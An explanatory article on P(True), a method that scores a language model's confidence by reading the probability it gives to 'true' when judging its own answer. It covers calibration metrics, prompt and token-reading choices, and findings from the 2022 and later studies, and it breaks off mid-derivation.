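# P(True): reading a language model's confidence from its judgment of its own answer

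## Three ways to read a model's confidence

P(True) is a confidence score for large language models. The model first answers a question. It is then prompted to judge whether that answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "true" is its confidence. The name comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that used the score to study how well models can evaluate their own answers.

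Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so an answer's wording is little help in judging whether it is true. A number that is usually high for right answers and low for wrong ones would help a person or program decide which answers to rely on. P(True) is one way to get such a number. The two main alternatives are the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer and a confidence level that it states in writing.

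### Next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises *e* to each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives positive probabilities that add up to 1, in this case 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

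To generate text, the system picks one token, appends it and computes the probabilities again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer on every run. The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The system divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

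A model answers questions the same way. Given the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a marker for the answer, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" once "Charles" is in place.

Next-token probabilities can also be used to classify text. In another example from the textbook, the prompt is the unfinished sentence 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is', and the classification comes from comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Both probabilities are available once the model has processed the prompt, so it doesn't have to generate any text. P(True) applies this method to the model's own answers.

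### Base models and preference-tuned models

What the probabilities mean depends on how developers trained the model. Jurafsky and Martin divide current training into four stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and trains the model to favour the better one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The last stage rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers.

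*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference by showing how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, then ran on into fragments of web-like text that mentioned the governor of Florida and an executive order. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. To get a base model to answer in a usable form, researchers often give it a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples of the task.

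Preference tuning changes both a model's manner and its training objective, and the change of objective matters more for confidence scores. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in text. Preference tuning favors the response that people like best, and that goal doesn't require the probabilities to keep matching any frequency.

### One question, three readings

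Suppose a model has answered the question about *The Origin of Species* with "Charles Darwin", and we want to know how confident it is in that answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

Answer likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the answer, given the question. If "Charles" had a probability of 0.80 and "Darwin" after it 0.95, the whole answer would have a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the logarithm of this product. Each further token can only lower the product, so many researchers average the logarithms instead, which gives this answer a score of about 0.87 after conversion back to a probability scale. This reading needs no second prompt, but it depends on how the answer is worded. The answer "Darwin" might hold another 0.15 of the probability, although it names the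 same man. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, describe such figures as measuring uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim rather than uncertainty about the claim.

Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "highly likely". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides that score by 100. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several variants, including one that asks for the answer and the confidence in a single reply. The method works on any model that produces text, including commercial models whose owners do not release token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out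 that it also yields the only kind of confidence number an ordinary user will ever see. They caution that this number does not separate whether the model has information about its own uncertainty from whether it can put that information into words. The number is also generated text, so it hides the alternatives the model could have written. If "90" had a probability of 0.5 and "80" a probability of 0.3, a reader who sees "90" learns nothing about "80".

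P(True) also begins with a prompt that contains the question and a proposed answer, but the model only has to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true", say 0.93. "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" no longer split the probability between them, because each can be judged in its own prompt and both can score 0.93. The same holds when several different answers are right, as in Lin and colleagues' example of naming any prime number below 208. No single prime can have a high likelihood if the model spreads its probability over all of them, but a model that can recognize primes could give each one a P(True) close to 1.

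| | Answer likelihood | Verbalized confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt requests | the answer | a degree of confidence | a verdict on the answer |
| Where the number comes from | probabilities of the answer's tokens | text that the model writes | probability of the token for "true" |
| Access required | token probabilities | text only | token probabilities |
| Score in the example | 0.76, or 0.87 per token | 0.90 | 0.93 |

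P(True) therefore combines a question to the model, as in verbalized confidence, with a number taken from token probabilities, as in answer likelihood. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) describes the method as prompting a model to judge its own output and taking the confidence from the log-probabilities at the position of the verdict. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "true" a probability of 0.55 and a model that gives it 0.99 both write "true", so the text alone doesn't show the difference in confidence that P(True) measures.

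P(True) is a hybrid, and researchers classify it differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) lists it under verbalized confidence because the model rates a proposed answer. Lin and colleagues used a nearly identical score, the log-probability of the token "True" after the model's answer, which they called the "indirect logit" and grouped with measures based on token probabilities. Tian and colleagues grouped it the same way, but several of their models were closed, so they estimated the probability by sampling the verdict repeatedly and counting how often it was "True". P(True) resembles verbalized confidence in that it depends on how the question about the answer is worded, whereas answer likelihood needs a question only to obtain the answer. It resembles the other token-probability measures in that it can't be read directly when a company hides those probabilities,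 only estimated by repeated sampling.

### Calibration and discrimination

To test any of these scores, a researcher needs each answer's confidence and a judgment of whether that answer is correct. The tests measure two separate qualities.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be right. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and only six are right, the gap is 0.3 and the model is overconfident. Calibration can only be judged over a set of answers.

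Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. A score that was 0.2 for every right answer and 0.1 for every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up calibration in one figure. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

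$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin and $N$ is the number of answers. An ECE of zero is perfect. The result depends on how predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Kim and Kang by default use ten bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

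The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gets a score of 0.25. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counted as half a win. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

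Three scores for the same ten answers, six of which are right, show how the measures differ. The first score is always 0.9, and the second is always 0.6. The third, a two-level score, is 0.8 for six answers, five of which are right, and 0.3 for the other four, one of which is right.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
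| Two-level, 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

The constant 0.6 has the best ECE, but it is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because it assigns the model's overall accuracy to every answer. The two-level score has a slightly worse ECE but does help distinguish them. Its AUROC is computed from the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 15 pairs, the same score in 8, and the lower score in 1.

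*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme hypothetical, in which a model has 50% accuracy on a task and a score assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. This score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, while a constant score of 0.5 has a perfect ECE of zero.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one constant, fitted on answers already known to be right or wrong. With two options, a constant of about 5.4 turns every 0.9 in the table's constant-score example into 0.6, which removes the whole calibration gap. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because the division cannot change the order of P(True) scores. A low ECE after such a correction is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful, and a low AUROC is a more serious finding than a high ECE.

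### Answering only when confidence is high

The main use of a confidence score is selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can reject a case, and credits Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener with the modern formulation in 2010.

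That formulation trades off coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, against selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. With the two-level score and a threshold of 0.5, the system answers six of the ten questions and gets one of them wrong. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and risk falls from 40% to about 17%. A researcher can lower the threshold step by step and plot risk against coverage to get a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is another common summary, and lower is better.

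Where to set the threshold depends on the price of a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a simple rule in which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer costs τ and an abstention counts as zero. With a probability *p* of being right, an answer has an expected value of *p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ, which simplifies to *p* − τ. The system should therefore answer exactly when *p* is above τ. For *C* right and *E* wrong answers to *N* questions, the average utility is

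$$U_\tau = \frac{(1-\tau)\,C - \tau E}{N}$$

Calibration matters here because the rule treats the score as a true probability. With τ at 0.75, one mistake cancels the gain from three right answers. Under the two-level score, the system gives only the six answers scored 0.8, for a utility of 0.05 per question. The constant score of 0.9 is always above τ, so the system answers every question and loses 0.15 per question. The constant score of 0.6 is always below τ, so the system answers none and its utility is zero.

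Kapikiran and colleagues argue that a model that is often wrong can still be put into service if its confidence is reliable, because it can decline to answer when its confidence is low, but that a model with uninformative confidence has no safe operating point. A weak model with very reliable confidence will still decline most of what people ask it.

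## From the question "is this answer correct?" to a number

To compute P(True), a researcher puts the question and the model's answer into a verification prompt and reads the probability of each verdict as the next token. Most of the practical difficulty is deciding which tokens count as a verdict.

### The verification prompt

Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, whereas Kapikiran and colleagues took the greedy answer. Sampling sometimes produces an answer that the model assigned low probability, so the choice of method affects which answers the model judges.

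The 2022 template gives a question, for example who the first president of the United States was, followed by a proposed answer, George Washington. It then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The proposed answer is:". This format suits a base model, which continues the text it is given. The expected continuation is "(A)" or "(B)", so P(True) under this template is the probability of the letter A. If the tokenizer splits "(A)", the first token may be a parenthesis that both options share, and the researcher has to read the letter's probability at the next position.

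Kadavath and colleagues adopted the true-or-false format after another format failed. They had first replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", so the model had to judge whether any of the other answers was right. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely.

The bare template tended to give scores close to 0.5, so they also put worked examples in front of it. One version used 20 examples from the same task. Another used a fixed set of six, covering arithmetic, trivia and fill-in-the-blank sentences, with three answers marked true and three marked false. This was the first fixed set they tried, and they did not tune it.

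Later papers keep the idea but vary the wording. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses almost the same question with lower-case letters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) asks whether the answer is correct and requests only "Yes" or "No". Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, send a follow-up message telling the model to be critical of its previous answer and reply with exactly one word, "True" or "False".

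### From logits to a score

The network processes the verification prompt in one forward pass, a single run that generates no text, and gives every token in the vocabulary a logit for the next position. Let $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ be the logits of "True" and "False". The softmax turns them into probabilities $p_T$ and $p_F$ by dividing $e^{\ell_T}$ and $e^{\ell_F}$ by the same total. If we set all other tokens aside and renormalize over these two, that total cancels:

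$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F} = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T} + e^{\ell_F}} = \sigma(\ell_T - \ell_F)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99. The formula gives the same score with log-probabilities, which many interfaces return instead of logits.

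A complication is that "True", "true" and the same words with a space in front are usually separate tokens, and a model can spread its probability over all of them. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the variants on each side before comparing them. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, take the highest logit on each side and ignore the rest. With $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ for the two sets of variants, the scores are

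$$P_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_t}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_t + \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} p_f} \qquad P_{\text{max}} = \sigma\Bigl(\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \ell_t - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \ell_f\Bigr)$$

Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.48 for "True", 0.12 for "true", 0.15 for "False" and 0.05 for "false", with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens.

| Reading | Calculation | Score |
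|---|---|---|
| "True" alone, without renormalizing | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sum over spellings | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) | 0.75 |
| Maximum over spellings | 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.15) | 0.76 |

The one-token reading is below 0.5 even though the spellings of "true" have three times as much probability as the spellings of "false". This reading depends on both the model's confidence in the answer and its tendency to reply in the requested format. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a one-token reading, the probability of the letter A.

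Summing and taking the maximum give nearly the same result here, but they differ more when the probability of one verdict is split between spellings and that of the other is not. If "True" had 0.40 and "False" and "false" had 0.25 each, the maximum would give 0.62 and the sum 0.44, on opposite sides of 0.5. The sum is easier to interpret because it gives the probability of "true" in any spelling, given that the next token is a verdict.

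Interfaces that provide probabilities often do so only for the 20 most likely tokens, and when a model is very confident, the opposite verdict can be missing from that list. *Know When You're Wrong* assigns a missing token a probability of zero, so an answer with 0.97 on "Yes" and no listed "No" gets a score of exactly 1. Several of Smith and Ferrie's variants would keep the 0.97, and if only the negative verdict were listed, they would subtract its probability from 1. In a related method that picks the best of several answers, Kapikiran and colleagues give a missing letter a small value based on the lowest log-probability on the list. These rules mostly affect scores near 0 and 1, where they can create or remove ties between confident answers.

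### When the interface hides the probabilities

When an interface returns only text, one can instead sample the verdict repeatedly and use the share of "True" replies as the probability. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question for their sampled probabilities, including their 2023 P(True) figures for ChatGPT.

Ten draws give a coarse estimate. With an underlying probability $p$ and $n$ independent draws, the standard error is

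$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.75$ and $n = 10$, the standard error is about 0.14, so counts of six and nine are both unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 470. With ten draws, the estimate can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so many answers tie.

Sampling noise distorts scores most at the top of the scale. An underlying probability of 0.98 produces ten "True" replies out of ten about 82% of the time, and so is scored as 1.0. An underlying 0.90 also gets that score about 35% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore look slightly overconfident among the answers scored 1.0. The noise also adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the expected Brier score, which is about 0.02 when $p = 0.75$ and $n = 10$.

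Tian and colleagues tried 20 draws with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and calibration did not meaningfully improve. This suggests noise was not the main source of the calibration error they measured, though an estimate from ten draws can still be imprecise for any single answer.

The sampling settings also affect the count. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that assigns a probability of 0.75 to "True" and 0.25 to "False" would reply "True" 90% of the time. Some interfaces also restrict sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, which was 0.7 by default for the Claude models in Tian and colleagues' experiments. With that setting, the same model would always reply "True", and the count would give 1.0.

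### First tokens that are not verdicts

The formula assumes that the next token is the start of a verdict, but instruction-tuned models often begin with "Sure" or a refusal instead. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, comparing the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. When they told the models to answer with only a single letter on the exam benchmark MMLU, the two differed for 9% of questions with Mixtral 8x7B and 51% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On opinion questions the mismatch reached 66%, partly because of refusals.

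These models date from 2023, and the largest Llama 2 had a mismatch of only 13% on MMLU, so the size of the problem depends on the model. A verdict with two options is also a simpler task than a four-way choice. Still, P(True) reads token probabilities in the same way, and renormalizing them can hide the problem. If "Sure" had a probability of 0.97, "True" 0.02 and "False" 0.01, the formula would return 0.67, even though "True" and "False" together had only 3% of the model's probability. Researchers can catch such cases by recording the total probability of the verdict tokens next to the score.

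That check fails when a valid token has another meaning. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a choice of option A. A verification prompt that labels "True" with the letter A can cause the same error.

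Cappelletti and colleagues address this by starting the model's reply with a phrase that leads straight into the choice, then reading the probabilities that follow. The 2022 template's unfinished sentence does the same for a base model, but in a chat format that sentence would normally end the user's message, and the model would start a fresh reply after it. Across eight instruction-tuned models, prefilling the reply raised average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points and improved calibration. The largest gain was for Gemma-2-9B, although an explicit instruction in the prompt raised that model's MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, nearly as high as the 72.1% it reached with prefilling. The study tested answers to questions, not verdicts on answers, so prefilling plausibly helps P(True) too, but they did not measure this.

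Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the problem worse because their first token is typically a marker that opens the reasoning. In a small test, Yeom and colleagues took Qwen3-8B's answers to LSQA, a benchmark of questions tied to particular cultures and languages, and read the verdict logits under two chat templates, one with thinking mode off and one with it on. The model generated no reasoning in either case. With thinking on, the median P(True) fell from 1.000 to 0.516 and AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572, close to chance, probably because that template makes reasoning the likely output at the position where the researchers read a verdict. ECE still improved, from 0.236 to 0.143, because the model was right about half the time and the scores were now near the middle. Choosing between the templates by ECE alone would therefore have favored the worse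 reading.

Smith and Ferrie let such models write a full reply, then find the last "True" or "False" and read the probabilities at that position. This finds the verdict, but the model has to generate text, and the score depends on the reasoning before the verdict.

### Labels and wording

Even when the first token is a verdict, a model's preference for the letter A, the first option listed or the word "True" can skew its probability. Worked examples can cause such a preference. When Wang and colleagues included a single formatting example whose answer was "C", the first-token reading for the largest Llama 2 selected C on about 85% of opinion questions, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to begin with a letter. Using equal numbers of true and false answers in the worked examples guards against the simplest such bias, a preference for the more frequent verdict.

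In the simplest case, a preference adds a constant $b$ to the difference between the logits, so the score becomes $\sigma(\ell_T - \ell_F + b)$. If the constant is the same for every question, it damages calibration but doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. Swapping the options reveals the preference. Suppose the unbiased difference is 1.1, which gives a score of 0.75, and the model adds 1 to the logit of whichever option is labeled A. The score is then 0.89 when "True" is option A and 0.52 when "False" is option A. Averaging the two logit differences before applying the sigmoid restores the score of 0.75.

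Swapping does not correct for a preference for the word "True" or "Yes". To address that, the researcher can ask whether the answer is *incorrect* and subtract the probability of "True" or "Yes" from 1, although this adds a negation that the model may handle badly. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these influences by crossing the position of the options, their labels and the answer words, and by including neutral labels.

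The direction of a model's word preference is hard to predict. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, using agreeing and negated wordings in English, German and Polish. The wording significantly changed the models' replies, but in English the models leaned towards "No". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others. These experiments used moral judgments, legal texts and logic problems, so they establish that the biases exist in yes-or-no questions but don't measure their size in P(True).

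In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept fixed the answers that two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, gave to 99 trivia questions. They asked about each answer using their original question, a paraphrase of it, and a question asking for the probability that the answer was incorrect. They call the score from the original question P(True), but the model writes the number out, so it is a form of verbalized confidence.

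The two alternative wordings moved scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 in either direction. Reversing the question shifted DeepSeek's scores less than paraphrasing it did (0.043 against 0.084) and Sonnet's slightly more (0.066 against 0.053). The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927, but with only nine wrong answers for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet, these differences could easily be chance. The score shifts are better evidence of the effect of wording because they don't depend on the number of errors. Phalod, who does read token probabilities, also found that the ranking of answers can change with the wording of the verification prompt.

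### The language of the verification prompt

Yeom and colleagues ran the largest test of how the question affects the reading, varying the language in which it was asked. They used ten instruction-tuned open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 960 items from each of three benchmarks: LSQA, TriviaQA and a multilingual version of MMLU. Each model received every item in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi and was asked to answer each version in all six languages, which produced 36 answers per item from each model. The model then judged every answer six times, once with the verification prompt in each language, for about 6.2 million verdicts in all.

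The question and the answer stayed the same while the language of the verification prompt changed. Accuracy was therefore fixed, and any change in the metrics had to come from P(True).

Averaged over the models and language combinations, calibration was poor on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
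| Multilingual MMLU | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.369 | 0.377 |
| TriviaQA | 0.316 | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

All three Brier scores are above 0.25, the score for a constant confidence of 0.5, so the P(True) readings taken as probabilities were worse than no information. The AUROC values are more encouraging, since on LSQA and TriviaQA a correct answer received a higher P(True) than an incorrect one in about four pairs out of five. An automated judge graded the answers on those two benchmarks and was somewhat stricter than human reviewers, which may account for part of the calibration error.

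Changing only the language of the verification prompt moved average ECE by up to 0.04 and average AUROC by up to 0.02. French prompts gave the lowest ECE on every benchmark, and Korean or Chinese prompts gave the highest. Discrimination improved by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA when the verification prompt was in the same language as the requested answer, but calibration did not improve.

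P(True) can shift greatly for a particular answer even when the average shift is small. In one case, a model was asked in English when the Great Fire of London occurred and correctly answered in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. P(True) was 1.00 when the verification prompt was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese, 0.0001 in Chinese and 0.00000003 in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues chose this example because it had the widest range among 109 answers that people had checked, so it does not show how far the score usually moves.

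The shifts were also large enough to change which model looked best calibrated. Switching the verification prompt from English to the other languages reliably reversed the ECE order of six of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models. Llama-3.2-3B fell from second place to ninth. No pair reliably changed places on AUROC or the Brier score.

Part of the effect may come from mixing languages within the prompt. Even the Hindi and Korean versions asked for the English words "True" and "False". Yeom and colleagues kept these labels because both words are single tokens in all ten tokenizers, while most of the tokenizers split at least one word of the French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi pairs. Translating the labels would have avoided the mixture, but the researchers would then have been comparing fragments of words, and the first token of a French label would often have been a single letter.

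## What the first large-model experiments found

Kadavath and colleagues published the first broad test of P(True) in July 2022. They used four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They began with questions for which people had written all the answer options, then asked the models about their own answers.

### From lettered options to separate verdicts

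The first experiments tested whether the models were calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt gave a question and its options, labeled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each letter. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, and from four other benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

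The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included five worked examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable correlation with accuracy, so a model could be well calibrated on a task it performed poorly on.

The lettered format partly explains the good calibration. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out an option in full, the default format in BIG Bench. A letter is a single token, and listing the options fixes the wording of each answer, so the probability isn't split among paraphrases.

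P(True) requires a model to judge one answer by itself, whereas choosing from a list only requires it to compare the options. The "none of the above" test, a step towards judging a single answer, failed with 5 worked examples and still failed with 20.

Asking about one option at a time worked much better. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues put the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one into separate true-or-false prompts. On BIG Bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

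Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense ran both kinds of test on newer models with MMLU questions (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). With lettered options, six base models had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10, so the calibration found in 2022 carried over. For P(True), they asked about each of a question's four options in turn. Because one option in four is right, a constant score of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The last column shows how much each model's Brier score improves on that of the constant score.

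| Base model | ECE of P(True) | Brier score | Improvement on a constant 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 | −3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 | 4% |

Only the largest Llama model clearly reproduces the 2022 result. Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE of the six models, but its Brier score is no better than that of a constant prediction, so its P(True) carries almost no information about which options are right. In all three families the larger model has the better Brier score, but the margins vary widely.

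### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge answers that they had generated themselves, on five tasks:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers
- Lambada, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage
- arithmetic problems, such as 5,476 plus 4,136
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, for which the model writes out its working
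- HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python programs that are then run against tests.

The researchers expected a model to find it harder to judge its own sampled answers than options written by people, and they suggested two reasons. One is that sampled answers lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid. A randomly chosen wrong option, such as Michael Jackson as the first president of the United States, is often easy to reject, while a sampled error is a mistake the model is inclined to make, such as naming James Monroe as the third president. The other is that a model may overrate its own output. They also pointed out that a language model usually has no explicit way of knowing whether it wrote a piece of text.

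The experiments used models of one size to generate answers and models of other sizes to judge them. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong for evaluators of every size. Larger models were better evaluators, even of their own answers.

This result favors the boundary explanation. If authorship were the main difficulty, the 800-million-parameter model should have had more trouble with its own answers than with those of the 52-billion-parameter model, but its own were easier to judge. The test isn't conclusive, because the AUROC compares answers to different questions. A small model tends to get only the easy questions right, so an evaluator can do well on its answers partly by recognizing easy questions.

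Later studies found the same pattern in instruction-tuned models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 models as generators and verifiers. When the generator was stronger, verifiers caught substantially fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's responses, so GPT-5 was worse at catching another strong model's errors than its own.

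There is also evidence that models overrate their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and compared how often each accepted its own wrong answers and those of other models. All six were more likely to accept their own, even after a statistical adjustment for how readily verifiers accepted each model's errors in general. Shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer could contribute, so the result doesn't establish that models favor an answer because they wrote it.

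### Good ranking with poor calibration

In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was much better at discrimination than at calibration until the prompt included examples from the task itself.

Kadavath and colleagues reported that "zero-shot" scores were poorly calibrated and close to 0.5 for typical samples. "Zero-shot" normally means that the prompt has no worked examples, but the histograms they cited in support came from the fixed prompt with six general examples, which they also called zero-shot. The scores near 0.5 are therefore not clear evidence of what happens when a prompt has no examples.

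With the six-example prompt, the largest model's scores for right and wrong answers differed noticeably, but the values were unreliable. On arithmetic, almost every sample scored above 0.5. In a hypothetical case, if every right answer scored 0.70 and every wrong one 0.55, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a system that accepted every answer scoring above 0.5 would accept all the wrong ones.

Using 20 examples from the task being tested improved calibration much more than AUROC. This may be because the examples show the model how often proposed answers to this kind of question are right, and it moves all its scores up or down accordingly. In the invented case, subtracting 0.5 from the difference between the two logits would turn 0.70 into 0.59 and 0.55 into 0.43. The order would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would now separate right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling could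 not make this correction, because dividing the logit difference by a positive constant never moves a score across 0.5.

The improvement has a practical cost, because anyone who wants the same benefit needs answers from their own task that someone has already graded.

The 20-example results also come from a more complex form of P(True), in which the prompt included five of the model's sampled answers to the question. Including these samples improved performance on the short-answer tasks by itself, and the effect of the 20 examples was measured against a six-example prompt that also included them. The main results for a single answer shown alone used the six-example prompt.

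Kadavath and colleagues also measured accuracy among only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. It was substantially higher than accuracy over all answers, and the gap grew with model size. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the six-example prompt seemed to do better on this measure than the prompt with 20 task examples, possibly because answers to those tasks are long.

### Does verification improve faster than generation?

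Kadavath and colleagues inferred from the growing gap that models improve faster at judging answers than at producing them. They noted that this fits the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But the gap alone can't support the inference, because it also depends on how often the model's answers are right.

Let $a$ be the model's overall accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that score above 0.5, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that do. Accuracy among the accepted answers is then

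$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Suppose a model accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and that these rates never change as the models get larger.

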